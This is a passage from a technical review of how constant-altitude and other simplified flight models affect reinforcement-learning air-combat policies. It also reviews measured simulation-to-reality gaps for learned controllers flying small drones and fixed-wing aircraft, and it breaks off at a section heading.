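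The fourth effect is roll delay. To change a 5 g turn to the left into one to the right, a pilot must roll the aircraft through 157 degrees. An aircraft that rolls at 180 degrees per second would need about 0.9 seconds, during which its lift points mostly in the wrong direction. Han and colleagues note that the bank angle can change instantly in the point-mass model, so even that model, which is one step more detailed than the kinematic model, omits this effect. Their own F-16 simulation, which has six degrees of freedom, limits both the size and the speed of control movements.

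Some researchers call three-degree-of-freedom (point-mass) models "far from the real situation", but the USAF Test Pilot School describes the point-mass model as almost universally accepted for aircraft performance. The two judgements concern different uses. A point-mass model predicts well how fast an aircraft can climb, accelerate or sustain a turn, because those depend on the total forces. It is less suited to studying how precisely a policy can point the nose. In the combat rules of Han and colleagues, an aircraft must keep its opponent within one degree of the nose, and at that precision a delay in rolling or pitching decides whether a shot counts.

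A detailed simulator adds many state variables that a policy can receive as inputs. Seong and Shim train in Digital Combat Simulator, a commercial flight simulator, and their policy receives 13 values describing its own motion, including roll and pitch, the rates of rotation, angle of attack, altitude, vertical speed and energy height. Of the 13, only airspeed has a counterpart among the policy inputs in Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator. Seong and Shim's reward also has terms for keeping altitude and angle of attack within safe ranges, which discourage crashes and stalls.

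When Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) moved to three dimensions, they wrote that missions in realistic simulated air combat are hard to accomplish because of nonlinear flight dynamics and imperfect situational awareness, neither of which was in their planar simulator.

### Checking the limits of the Swiss simulator

The published limits of the planar Swiss simulator allow a test against these formulas. Its first aircraft type turns at up to 5 degrees per second at any speed from 100 to 900 knots. The load factor that a real level turn would need at that rate is n = √(1 + (ωV/g)²):

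| Speed | Radius at 5 degrees per second | Load factor a real level turn needs | Turn rate of a real 5 g level turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 knots | 590 m | 1.1 g | None: the wing stalls first |
| 300 knots | 1,770 m | 1.7 g | 17.8 degrees per second |
| 600 knots | 3,540 m | 2.9 g | 8.9 degrees per second |
| 900 knots | 5,310 m | 4.2 g | 5.9 degrees per second |

At 300 knots, the simulated fighter turns at less than a third of the rate of a real 5 g turn, and its circle has more than three times the radius. The comparison is fair for a brief turn, because scaling the F-15C's figures with the square of the speed gives a lift limit of about 5.3 g at 300 knots and 10,000 feet, so a fighter of that class could just reach 5 g. It could not hold 5 g there for long, but even the F-15C's best sustained turn rate, 13.0 degrees per second at about 555 knots, is more than twice the simulator's limit.

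The second aircraft type turns at no more than 3.5 degrees per second, which corresponds to only 1.4 g at 300 knots. Neither type behaves like a fighter in a close fight, except perhaps the first type near its top speed, where its limit of 5 degrees per second corresponds to a believable 4.2 g.

The lower end of the range has the opposite problem. By the same scaling, an F-15C at 100 knots and 10,000 feet could generate lift equal to only about 60 percent of its weight, so it could not fly level. The Rafale, on which the Swiss group based its aircraft, has different wings and a different stall speed, but every fighter stalls at some speed and the simulator does not model this.

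The fixed turn rate also removes corner speed, the speed at which an aircraft's turn rate is highest. In the real formulas, an aircraft flying faster or slower than this turns at a lower rate. In the simulator, speed changes only the turn radius, which is always smallest at 100 knots.

The simulator lets aircraft gain energy far more easily than real ones can. Going from 100 to 900 knots adds about 10.8 kilometres of energy height. For the second type, which is limited to 600 knots, the span is 4.7 kilometres. A real aircraft would have to gain that energy from its engine or from a dive. The F-104G's ideal climb to 35,000 feet and Mach 2 adds energy height at an average of no more than about 150 metres per second. At that rate, going from 100 to 900 knots would take more than a minute.

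It is less clear how long a change of speed takes in the simulator. The published table lists a limit on speed but none on acceleration, and the usage notes for *hhmarl 2D*, the simulator's code, mention no acceleration limit among the main settings. The program could still change speed gradually rather than jumping between values, but the rate of change would not depend on thrust or drag, which the simulation does not model.

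A real aircraft flying the first type's 36-second half-circle at 900 knots would pull 4.2 g throughout and produce about 18 times as much lift-induced drag as in straight flight. Its engine and altitude would determine whether it could keep its speed, as the simulated aircraft does.

The limits are therefore too strict on turning over most of the speed range and too lenient on speed, which carries no penalty. Raising the turn-rate cap would correct only the first error, and only at some speeds, because no single cap fits both 300 and 900 knots.

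### Which way each simplification pushes

The next table compares a simulated aircraft with a real one at the same speed. The first five rows apply to any constant-altitude simulator, and the last five to those that also use a kinematic model.

| Simplification | What it removes | Effect on the simulated aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange of height and speed | Storing speed as height and regaining it in a dive | Handicaps it, most of all when it flies well above corner speed |
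| No vertical or steeply banked diving turns | Gravity tightening or widening a turn | Handicaps it where a real aircraft would turn over the top; spares it the wide turn at the bottom |
| One air density | Changes in lift and thrust with height | Depends on the altitude chosen; at 25,000 feet, denies it the better turning lower down |
| No ground | The height needed to recover from a dive | Flatters it, though it has no dives to recover from |
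| Flat geometry | The vertical angle to an opponent | Flatters an attacker, who aims in one direction only; handicaps a defender |
| No stall | The loss of lift at low speed | Flatters it at low speed |
| No drag in turns | The energy cost of a high load factor | Flatters it, more so in long turns |
| No thrust limit | The time and power needed to accelerate | Flatters it, by an amount that depends on how the code changes speed |
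| No roll delay | The time needed to reverse a turn | Flatters it slightly |
| One turn-rate cap for all speeds | Corner speed | With the Swiss limits, handicaps it at most flying speeds |

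## How does the missing vertical change what a policy learns?

A policy can learn only the manoeuvres its simulator allows, and training reinforces those that earn reward. Policies trained on a flat map should therefore fight differently from policies trained with altitude, and in the published studies they do. But the studies also differ in aircraft, weapons, opponents and rewards, so it is easier to identify the tactics in each than to tell how much of the difference comes from altitude.

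### Tactics on a flat map

Selmonaj and colleagues plotted the flights of their trained aircraft in the constant-altitude simulator. The paths bend into circles as each aircraft tries to get behind an opponent. The reward encourages this, since destroying an opponent from behind earns more. Aircraft can also get stuck circling, so the researchers programmed their scripted opponents to flee at random now and then.

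Real pilots also circle to get on an opponent's tail, but under different physics. The simulator caps the turn rate at the same value for every speed, so an agent can slow down to tighten its circle without reducing its maximum turn rate. The published results do not break down the speeds the agents chose, so it is unclear whether they learned to exploit this.

Most of the agents' losses came in head-on passes where both aircraft fired and each was equally likely to destroy the other. The simulator's limits help explain why. Two aircraft flying at each other at 600 knots apiece cover the cannon's 2 km range in just over three seconds. If the opponent's firing cone reaches 10 degrees to either side, an aircraft turning as hard as it can needs about two and a half seconds to get out of it, even if the opponent flies straight.

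Simulating altitude would prevent some of these exchanges, but not all. An aircraft that arrives 350 metres higher or lower than its opponent is outside the cone at 2 km, unless the opponent pitches towards it. But if both aircraft start at the same height, a 5 g pull-up gets one of them out of the cone only about 0.2 seconds sooner than the flat turn does.

Some agents also flew off the edge of the map, an edge that the real sky does not have. Selmonaj and colleagues tried rewarding the escape policy for keeping its distance and flying fast, but the faster agents left the map more often, and a reward made only of penalties kept agents alive longer. Even the fight policy sometimes fled across the boundary when its own side heavily outnumbered the opponents. The researchers suspect that it had too little training in lopsided fights.

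In three-against-three fights, the best of the 16 commander designs won 63.7 percent, lost 16.2 percent and drew the rest, while the weakest designs won 42.7 percent. The best commander won more than half its fights with up to five aircraft a side. At ten and fifteen a side, most fights ended in draws, with at least one aircraft left on each team when time ran out, even though the time limit for these fights had been doubled to 1,000 steps. If a step lasts the usual 0.1 seconds, that is 100 seconds, in which the more agile aircraft type can turn less than three half-circles.

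### Tactics with altitude

The F-16 policy of Han and colleagues picks one of eight predefined manoeuvres every second, including a climb, a loop, and low and high yo-yos. In a low yo-yo, the aircraft dives below the opponent's path to gain speed and then pulls back towards it. In a high yo-yo, it climbs to slow down. The vertical offset is a fifth of the height the aircraft would gain by converting all its speed into altitude, or about 640 metres at 250 metres per second.

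In one fight that Han and colleagues analyse, both aircraft start at 5,000 metres and Mach 0.9. After each merge, when the two aircraft pass each other, the policy chooses a low yo-yo. The dive restores speed lost in the turn, and the extra speed raises the turn rate if the aircraft has dropped below corner speed. The policy begins to score hits after 101 seconds and wins at 145 seconds without taking damage.

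In a second fight, the policy uses a tactic that nobody put in the library. Over 110 seconds, it draws its opponent down with repeated dives. The opponent's script makes it climb whenever it is below 1,000 metres, so its next move near the ground is predictable. The policy gets behind the opponent as it climbs, a tactic the researchers call "Dive and Chase".

The researchers supplied the yo-yos, so the policy learned only when to use them. It won 85.75 percent of 400 fights against the full script, but only 53 to 56.5 percent against versions without the rule about climbing. Much of its advantage therefore came from exploiting one predictable habit of the script's. A flat simulator could not teach this trick because it depends on the ground, a boundary that altitude adds and that the script handled badly.

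A fixed altitude may also be a problem in long-range combat, even though the flying is less acrobatic. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presents an open simulator for such combat, built on JSBSim. In one task, an F-16 has to avoid a missile launched from 40 to 80 km away. The policy sets a heading and an altitude, with the throttle fixed at maximum. It receives the place and time of the launch but not the missile's current position, and its only reward is the distance by which the missile misses.

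The policy learned to fly away from the launch point and to descend, which pilots also practise in training. Descending helps because air at 2,000 metres is about twice as dense as at 8,000 metres, so it slows the missile more. An aircraft in Dantas and colleagues' constant-altitude simulator could only turn away.

Seong and Shim gave their policy direct control of the ailerons, elevator, rudder and thrust, with no manoeuvre library. Greater energy height increases the reward for a good pursuit position and reduces the penalty for a bad one. A separate term rewards an energy height above about 5,800 metres, which is that of an aircraft flying at 450 knots at 10,000 feet.

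In a fight with a faster Su-30, which was not in its training, the policy first chased the opponent directly and could not get close enough. After about 50 seconds it dived out of the opponent's plane of turn, temporarily letting its nose drift further off target, and came back inside the opponent's circle, turning at 21 degrees per second. No one had demonstrated this maneuver, called a low yo-yo, to the policy. However, the reward encouraged it to manage height and speed together as energy, so that idea came from the designers.

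Altitude alone was not enough to produce such flying. In the same simulator, Seong and Shim trained a simpler network that received only the current state of the fight, not its history. It won 3.7 percent of its fights against an F-16, while the full network won 86.3 percent. A flat-map policy and a three-dimensional one can therefore differ for reasons other than the number of dimensions.

### The Swiss group adds altitude

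The Swiss group's two simulators offer the most obvious comparison. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, keeps a commander that directs lower-level policies but replaces the kinematic aircraft with JSBSim models. Each aircraft type now has three lower-level policies, one to attack, one to seek a position behind the opponent and one to defend. These train one against one, first against simple opponents and later against copies and mixtures of earlier policies. The commander then trains in three-against-three fights.

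The group reports far better results than in the flat simulator, but the table shows how much else changed.

| | Constant-altitude simulator | JSBSim simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Two types based on the Rafale | F-16 and A-4 |
| Policy's commands | Heading change and speed setting | Aileron, elevator, rudder, throttle |
| Weapons | Cannon; rockets for one type | Cannon only |
| Cannon cone | 2 or 4.5 km; 70 or 85 percent chance of destruction | 3.5 km; 80 percent chance per step |
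| Opponents' behaviour | Fight 75 percent, flee 25 percent | Attack 70 percent, seek position 20 percent, defend 10 percent |
| Time limit in large fights | Twice the usual limit | Ten times the limit in training |
| Three against three | 63.7 percent won, 20.1 percent drawn | 90 percent won, 3 percent drawn |
| Ten against ten | Mostly drawn | 83 percent won, 6 percent drawn |

The rise from mostly draws to 83 percent wins does not show that altitude helps a policy win. The longer time limit could account for much of it, since the researchers extended the limit because large fights were ending mainly in draws. The researchers also trained both sets of opponents themselves, and those opponents chose their tactics by fixed probabilities, without a commander. The win rate would rise if the new opponents flew the harder aircraft badly, so it cannot distinguish a strong policy from a weak opponent.

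The paper's other comparison is sounder because it uses the same simulator and opponents. A single network, with no commander or lower-level policies, won none of its ten-against-ten fights and lost 94 percent. This supports splitting the task in two when the aircraft are hard to fly, though the single network was also trained without the stages.

It is also unclear whether the new agents learned to use height. The paper describes their tactics by how often the commander chose each lower-level policy (72 percent attack, 21 percent position and 7 percent defence at ten a side) and does not analyse altitude or energy. Its reward has no energy term, and the part that rewards a good position shrinks as the aircraft banks. By the published formula, an aircraft in a level 5 g turn, which requires 78.5 degrees of bank, gets less than 1 percent of the position reward it would get with its wings level.

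The discount factor also discourages trading height in manoeuvres such as the low yo-yo, which gives up position now for an advantage several seconds later. The policy of Han and colleagues decides once a second with γ at 0.95, so a reward ten seconds away keeps 60 percent of its value. In the JSBSim simulator, γ is 0.995 but a step lasts only 0.01 seconds. If the policy acts at every step, the same reward keeps 0.7 percent of its value, about as little as in the flat simulator. The rewards given at every step reduce this effect, but they mostly favour a good position now.

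The simulation has better flight physics, but its weapon is still a cone with a fixed kill probability, and the new probability applies at each 0.01-second step. An aircraft that stays in a firing opponent's cone for three steps has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving, even 3 km away. Han and colleagues instead require the target to be within 1 km and one degree of the nose for a total of one second. Training with the wider, longer cone rewards precise flying less, however accurate the aerodynamics are. The aircraft model and the weapon model both shape the tactics, and the paper's results cannot separate their effects.

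### Moving a policy from a simple simulator to a fuller one

Dantas and colleagues write that the closer a simulator is to reality, the more of what an agent learns transfers. A clean test of this for altitude would run a policy trained on a flat map, unchanged, in a simulator with altitude, against the same opponents and under the same weapon rules. No such test is known for air combat, so nobody can yet say how much performance a combat policy loses when it moves from a flat map to a simulator with altitude.

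*Reinforcement Learning based Air Combat Maneuver Generation* (Özbek and Koyuncu, 2022) resembles such a test because it trained agents first in two dimensions and then in three. However, its 2-D vehicle can accelerate at up to 600 metres per second squared, about 61 g, and can move backwards. When it hits an obstacle, it backs up and tries again, which shows that a policy readily adopts a manoeuvre no aeroplane can fly.

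For the 3-D stage they switched to HARFANG, a game platform with flight dynamics based on the F-16. They also changed the agent's observations, controls and rewards. Training did not work at first, so they had the agent imitate the game's autopilot. The 3-D agent is therefore a new policy with a different teacher, and the study does not report a drop in performance from one simulator to the other.

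The closest direct test is *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023), in which a policy learned to steer around another aircraft and return to its route. It trained for about three years of simulated flight in a two-dimensional simulator with massless aircraft. The researchers then moved the policy to fuller simulations and to a full-size Cessna 208, a single-engine turboprop, which they flew in a live demonstration in 2021.

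When the policy's steering commands went directly to the aircraft's controller, the aircraft oscillated because its real dynamics differed from the training model. Osipychev and colleagues instead ran the policy forward inside its own flat simulator, recorded the path it would fly, and sent that path to the autopilot as 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart. The autopilot then corrected for the mismatch. In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the system avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 percent of the time, and most failures began with the two aircraft too close together. The researchers do not name the simulator that produced this figure or give a comparable one for the training simulator, so the result does not show how much performance the policy lost outside training.

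The task also suited a flat model. The other aircraft never reacted, and the training limits were deliberately stricter than the Cessna's own. The simulated aircraft turned at no more than 3 degrees per second, while the real one can manage 5. At the top simulated speed of 100 metres per second, a 3-degree-per-second turn needs only 28 degrees of bank and 1.13 g. At such a low load factor, the aircraft loses little speed in a turn and altitude barely matters, unlike in a close fight at several g.

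An accidental test in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* supports the same conclusion. A bug made turning about twice as hard in training as it should have been. The policy lost only a little performance when the researchers corrected the simulator, and it intercepted targets in real flight. In both cases, the policy trained on a less agile aircraft than it later flew. The flat Swiss simulator also understates how hard a fighter can turn, but it overstates how easily the aircraft can gain and keep speed, and neither study tests that kind of error.

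In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, the Swiss group (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) connected its JSBSim-trained agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use. This link would allow a further test between simulators. In one mode, JSBSim still computes the flight and VR-Forces only displays it among other aircraft, so the physics does not change. In the other, VR-Forces computes the motion from the agents' commands. Only the second mode could reveal a transfer gap, and the group has published no win rates from it. Both simulators model altitude, so a drop in win rate would not measure the effect of leaving altitude out.

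Without a clean test, some conclusions from planar studies have been shown only for a flat map. For example, Selmonaj and colleagues found that a commander that can choose between two opponents generally does better than one that can choose among three. That ranking might hold or reverse when altitude is added. The evidence does support the narrower claim that a policy trained on a flat map cannot have learned tactics such as the low yo-yo or the dive into denser air.

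### Whether high-level choices survive

A defender of planar training could accept all this and still argue that a flat simulator teaches the right decisions. On this view, whom to engage and when to leave depend mainly on the number of aircraft, their distances and their headings, which the simulator includes. A separate controller can handle the flying, and an engineer can replace it without changing the policy that makes the decisions.

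The air-traffic result fits this argument well. The policy's steering commands failed on the aircraft, but its choice of route worked once an autopilot flew it. *BVR Sim* offers some support from combat. A policy that chose heading, altitude and speed trained only with the F-16, then commanded four aircraft types it had never flown. With a controller adapted to each type, it won 45.5 percent of its fights on average. So the decisions carried over to some extent, but all of these aircraft were JSBSim models in three dimensions. The policy had already trained with altitude, and the test changed only the aircraft and its controller.

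Choosing a target depends on altitude more than it seems to. The flat commander of Selmonaj and colleagues earned a bonus for attacking an opponent less than 5 km away and within 15 degrees of the nose. Suppose an opponent is 1 km ahead on the map and 3 km higher. A commander that receives only map positions would treat it as an ideal target, though it is 3.2 km away and 72 degrees above the horizon, and an aircraft would lose a great deal of speed climbing to it. If all the aircraft stay at similar heights, the error is small and the commander would probably choose the same target.

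Deciding when to leave a fight is more fragile. Whether an aircraft can escape depends on its speed, its height and the energy of the aircraft chasing it. The flat commander learned with an escape policy that could fly fast with no fuel or drag penalty. In more than half of fights with up to three aircraft a side, that policy got away from the best fight policy without a loss. With real energy limits, the same decision to leave could come too late. At long range, Scukins and colleagues' policy learned an escape that includes a descent, which a flat policy would not include.

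The commander is also hard to treat as a separate part because, as Selmonaj and colleagues note, it adapts only to the particular lower-level policies it trained with. It learns to choose based on when those policies tend to win, and that changes if they are replaced. The Swiss group could test how much this matters by placing its flat-trained commander above the JSBSim attack and defence policies and comparing it with the commander trained with them, using the same opponents and time limit.

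## How large is the gap when learned controllers fly small real aircraft?

Most of the transfer tests described so far ran from one simulator to another. Researchers have also flown learned policies on real aircraft, nearly always small ones, and some measured how flight differed from simulation, though they used different metrics. Tracking error is the distance between an aircraft's intended and actual paths. Success rate is the share of tasks completed, and lap time measures speed. Prediction error is the distance between where the simulator expects the aircraft to be and where it really is. A policy can do well on one of these metrics and badly on another, so a figure for the gap means little unless the reader knows which metric was used.

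### A flat combat policy in a flat room

McGrew, How, Williams and Roy (2010), in *Air-Combat Strategy Using Approximate Dynamic Programming*, took a constant-altitude combat policy out of the simulator and flew it on small aircraft in an indoor test space at MIT. The fight was one against one, in level flight and at fixed speed. They trained the policy by estimating how good each of many sampled situations was and improving those estimates repeatedly. At each step it chose to roll left, roll right or hold its bank angle φ, which set the turn rate:

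ψ̇ = (g/v) tan φ

This is equivalent to the level-turn formula, because tan φ equals √(n² − 1). The model therefore represented level turns correctly, including the time needed to roll, which the Swiss simulator leaves out.

The simulator's simplifications cause little error at this scale. The aircraft flew at about 2.5 metres per second, and the learning aircraft could bank to 23 degrees, slightly further than its opponent. At that angle the load factor is only 1.09, so turning adds little drag and a fixed speed is a fair approximation. Converting all of its speed into height would lift the aircraft only 32 centimetres.

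The flight test also took place at constant altitude, held by a separate controller, so both aircraft stayed in the horizontal plane that the policy covered. Motion-capture cameras, which track markers on a vehicle from around the room, supplied positions almost as exact as those in simulation. McGrew and colleagues used the flights as a demonstration and made their numerical comparisons in simulation, so the flights show that the policy worked but don't measure how much performance it lost. An opponent free to climb would have broken the constant-altitude assumption that made the transfer possible.

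### Fixed-wing aircraft outdoors

*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021) tested a network on a narrower task in harder conditions. The network had to hold a commanded roll and pitch on the Skywalker X8, a 3.8 kg flying wing that cruises at 18 metres per second. It set the two control surfaces directly 50 times a second, while a pilot or a conventional autopilot handled the throttle.

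The team built its simulator from wind-tunnel measurements and fluid-dynamics calculations, then checked it against a short flight with rapidly oscillating control surfaces. The predicted forces and moments still differed significantly from the measured ones, most of all the moment that pitches the nose up and down.

In the first flights, the aircraft oscillated so much in pitch that the team had to halve the network's commands to keep it in the air, although the simulated aircraft had flown smoothly. The researchers suspected that their model overestimated the aircraft's natural damping, but cutting the pitch damping by a factor of ten helped only somewhat. When they then increased the delay between command and control movement in the simulator, similar oscillations appeared there.

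The researchers had estimated the real delay at about 10 milliseconds. A network trained with a 100-millisecond delay flew almost without oscillation and better than one trained with a more accurate delay, so they kept that value even though they considered it a large overestimate. Varying the simulated aircraft's parameters during training was also crucial.

The final network responded to sudden changes in commanded attitude about as well as ArduPlane, a widely used open-source autopilot. Its control signals were 2 percent rougher in the roll test and 44 percent rougher in the pitch test, on a measure that combines the size and frequency of control movements. It also settled at a consistent offset from the commanded attitude, which it had not done in simulation. Adding an estimate of the offset to each command removed the error.

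The test conditions favoured the autopilot. Both controllers flew in wind averaging about 12.5 metres per second, 70 percent of the aircraft's cruise speed. After the autopilot flew, the aircraft suffered structural damage, and the team repaired it with a new wing and duct tape before the network flew. The network therefore controlled an aircraft that no longer matched its model or the one the autopilot had flown. Because the benchmark is another controller, the result shows that the network was good enough to fly, but not how much of its simulated accuracy it kept in real flight.

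The aircraft still rolled left more slowly than right because the simulator overstated the propeller's twisting effect, so the network had learned to counteract a force that was mostly absent in flight. In a brief test, the aircraft rolled more evenly with a new network trained without that force. This was a parametric error, so changing one value in the simulator corrected it.

In the October 2026 flights reported in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, the network commanded the throttle as well as the control surfaces, with no autopilot underneath, and flew towards targets that existed only in software. It passed through a stationary target on five of six runs and turned away about 70 metres short on the other. By comparison, it had succeeded almost every time in the easiest simulated stage, where the target barely moved.

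Against a virtual target moving at 8 metres per second, the aircraft came within 3 metres on four of eight runs and missed by up to 8 metres on two. The team aborted the other two when the aircraft steered away, probably because its estimate of the target's position was far outside the range seen in training. In simulated tests of moderate difficulty, the policy succeeded 47 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the direction of approach. Four out of eight is within that range, but with so few runs the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 78 percent. The flights therefore don't show a gap, but they don't rule out a large one either.

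The policy's odd behaviors are better evidence of transfer. In simulation it swung the rudder back and forth and reduced the throttle after losing track of the target, and it did both in real flight. These behaviors probably would not have appeared if the real aircraft's dynamics had been very different from the simulator's.

This happened even though the aerodynamic model was rough. Its fit to data from the two better test flights scored about 0.8 for lift, where 1 is a perfect match, but 0.11 or less for sideways force. The researchers judged this good enough because they planned to vary the aircraft's parameters during training.

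In earlier flights, the network received fresh data 10 to 20 times a second, but it had trained on 40 to 50 updates a second. The researchers list matching the two rates among their key insights. Data that arrive 10 times a second can be up to 100 milliseconds old, a longer delay than the one that upset the larger aircraft in El Hariry and colleagues' simulations. So in both fixed-wing studies, timing errors did more harm than the known aerodynamic errors.

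### Quadrotors and lap times

Most measurements of transfer come from quadrotors, small aircraft that fly and steer by varying the thrust of four rotors. In the best-known result, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced a policy against three human champions on a seven-gate track (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). The policy won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. It used only an onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. The researchers had corrected their simulator with data from real flights.

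These races showed that a policy trained in a simulator could fly a real aircraft close to its limits. They compared the policy with human pilots, not with its own performance in simulation, so they do not measure the sim-to-real gap. Four of the policy's ten defeats involved a collision with the opponent, a hazard it had not trained for because it flew alone in training.

*ASTER* (2026) compares simulated and real flight times for a quadrotor with a load slung beneath it. On a single loop, the policy took 0.98 seconds in simulation and 1.34 seconds in flight, or 37 percent longer. On a double loop, it took 2.87 and 3.14 seconds, a difference of 9 percent. The extra time was similar on both tracks (0.36 and 0.27 seconds), which suggests that most of the delay occurs at one point, such as the start, and does not build up along the track. Top speeds differed by no more than 6 percent, and the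 real aircraft reached the higher top speed on the single loop.

In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept training the policy after it left the simulator. They started with a cautious policy trained on a simple model, then used each batch of real flight data to correct the model and retrain the policy. On a straight back-and-forth course, the top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second after about 100 seconds of flying. The first policy was deliberately slow, but it shows that a policy can transfer without crashing and still reach less than a third of the achievable speed.

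They also calculated the fastest possible lap for an ideal aircraft with the same command limits and no delays. The real quadrotor took 2.60 seconds on a figure of eight, 16 percent longer than the calculated 2.24, and 2.30 seconds on the back-and-forth course, 54 percent longer than the calculated 1.49. The researchers attribute the larger difference to delays, abrupt reversals and aerodynamic effects that the ideal model leaves out. These percentages combine the model's errors with whatever the policy still had to learn, so they are upper limits on the lap-time gap.

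### Tracking error and height

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, compared four learning algorithms with a conventional controller on four control problems, one of which was flying a real quadrotor. One of their tracking measures multiplies the size of the error at each moment by the time elapsed and adds up the results:

ITAE = ∫ t · |e(t)| dt

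An error that persists late in the flight therefore counts more than a brief one at the start. A small constant offset, like the one Bøhn and colleagues saw on their fixed-wing aircraft, would greatly raise this score.

Several quadrotor studies found such persistent errors in height or thrust. The simulator in *Efficient Knowledge Transfer for Jump-Starting Control Policy Learning of Multirotors* (2026) used the real aircraft's mass and measured motor response, but in flight the policy's thrust commands showed a constant offset that was absent from simulation. The quadrotor held a fixed position to within 5.5 centimetres, but its average error on moving paths was 26 centimetres. *Simultaneous learning of state-to-state minimum-time planning and control* (2025) describes two outdoor runs in which a quadrotor lost height at first but reached its waypoints. The researchers attribute the height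 loss to an aggressive policy, a mismatch in the low-level controller's settings, and communication delay.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AirGym*, show in simulation why height is so sensitive. They tested a trained hovering policy while changing one property of the simulated aircraft at a time. Greater inertia, slower motors and delayed rotation measurements disturbed the aircraft only briefly, and its height error averaged a fraction of a millimetre. When they changed the throttle needed to hover by 20 percent, the aircraft settled 64 centimetres too low or 43 centimetres too high, depending on the direction of the change. Battery charge and payload both affect a real drone's hover throttle. A simulator that fixes altitude hides this error because the simulated aircraft cannot rise or fall.

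Huang and colleagues flew a figure of eight outdoors in a moderate breeze, using policies trained with and without domain randomisation. At 1.6 metres per second, randomisation cut the relative tracking error from 0.073 to 0.043 and raised the success rate from 30 to 60 percent. At 2.5 metres per second, the error fell from 0.11 to 0.082 and the success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent. These figures all come from real flight, so they measure the benefit of randomisation but not the gap between simulation and reality. Even at these walking and jogging speeds, the better policy failed in 40 to 50 percent of attempts.

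In other cases the match looks close because researchers adjusted the simulator first. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly equivalent performance in simulation and reality across six tasks, including landing and racing, but supports this with plots and images of the flights and gives no figure for the difference. Before training, the researchers measured a communication delay of about 90 milliseconds with the computer on the ground and under 30 with it on board. They then added delays to the simulator and tuned its low-level controller until the simulated and real aircraft responded alike to the same command. The close agreement is an achievement, but it was obtained with a simulator fitted to one quadrotor.

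### Predicting the next instant

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained two quadrotor policies against each other, one to pursue and one to evade, and then flew the pursuer on a real drone while the evader stayed in simulation. For each 0.01-second step, they compared the position the simulator predicted with the one motion capture recorded. The typical difference was 9 millimetres horizontally and 3 millimetres vertically.

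If that error had the same direction at every step, the prediction would be off by 90 centimetres after one second. If its direction varied randomly, the errors would mostly cancel and leave about 9 centimetres. A single-step error figure cannot distinguish these cases, so measuring drift over longer stretches of flight is a more demanding test.

The pursuer flew for 28 seconds without crashing and made seven catches, about one every four seconds. In simulation, with an arena of the same size, the average time to a catch was 3.8 seconds, counting each failure as ten seconds. The similarity is encouraging, though the simulated episodes began from random positions and the real flight was continuous. The lack of crashes is limited evidence of reliability, because the pursuer crashed or left the arena in about 14 percent of simulated episodes, and at that rate it would complete seven episodes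 without either failure about a third of the time. Gavin and colleagues say that only a larger set of real flights could establish the catch rate.

### Success rates and the difficulty of the test

A success rate depends heavily on how hard the test is. Huang and colleagues threw balls and cubes at a real quadrotor at 10 to 15 metres per second, and it dodged more than 90 percent of them in over 20 trials. In their simulated tests, policies trained on slower balls avoided at most 35 percent of balls thrown at 10 metres per second. The simulated throws were probably harder to avoid, so the difference between the two figures is not good evidence that the policy flew better in reality than in simulation.

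*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a policy in a second simulator as well as on a real quadrotor. The policy was transferred without further training from the simulator it had learned in to Gazebo, a robotics simulator, running the real autopilot software. Over 100 flights, positions in the two simulators typically differed by 37 centimetres, and a penalty for velocity errors differed by 13.2 percent. On the real quadrotor, the policy reached all 12 of its goals. It hit nothing on 11 of the 12 legs and intruded 8 centimetres into an obstacle on the other, compared with a worst intrusion of 9.7 centimetres in Gazebo. Two simulators can thus differ by as much as some studies report between simulation and flight, so it is hard to tell how much of a measured gap comes from the choice of simulator.

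### The measurements side by side

The table includes only studies that allow some comparison between a simulated or calculated value and a real one.

| Study | Aircraft | Simulator | Quantity | Simulated | Real | Real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bøhn and colleagues | Fixed-wing, 3.8 kg | Six degrees of freedom, wind-tunnel data | Offset from commanded attitude | No consistent offset | Consistent offset | Two days of tests |
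| *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* | Fixed-wing, 2.9 kg | Six degrees of freedom | Success, stationary target | Nearly 100 percent | 5 of 6 | 6 |
| *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* | Fixed-wing, 2.9 kg | Six degrees of freedom | Success, moving target | 47 to 83 percent | 4 of 8 | 8 |
| *ASTER* | Quadrotor with slung load | Training simulator | Time, single loop | 0.98 s | 1.34 s | One track |
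| *ASTER* | Quadrotor with slung load | Training simulator | Time, double loop | 2.87 s | 3.14 s | One track |
| Ren and colleagues | Quadrotor, 192 g | Ideal model without delays | Lap time, figure of eight | 2.24 s (calculated limit) | 2.60 s | About 100 s of learning in flight |
| Gavin and colleagues | Quadrotor | Custom, with drag and delays | Position after 0.01 s | Reference | 9 mm off horizontally, 3 mm vertically | 28 s of flight |
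| *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* | Quadrotor | Gazebo with real autopilot software | Deepest intrusion into an obstacle | 9.7 cm | 8 cm | 12 legs |

In the two studies that compare times, the real aircraft took 9 to 54 percent longer than the simulated or ideal one. There were too few flights to estimate the size of the gap in success rates.

These figures come from selected policies. More than 120 policies were trained for the October 2026 fixed-wing flights, and the reported results are from the one that worked in the air. Bøhn and colleagues likewise made their comparison after fixing the oscillations that had nearly grounded their first networks. The gap is larger for a first attempt, and sometimes large enough to crash the aircraft.

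### Why the numbers do not carry over to fighters

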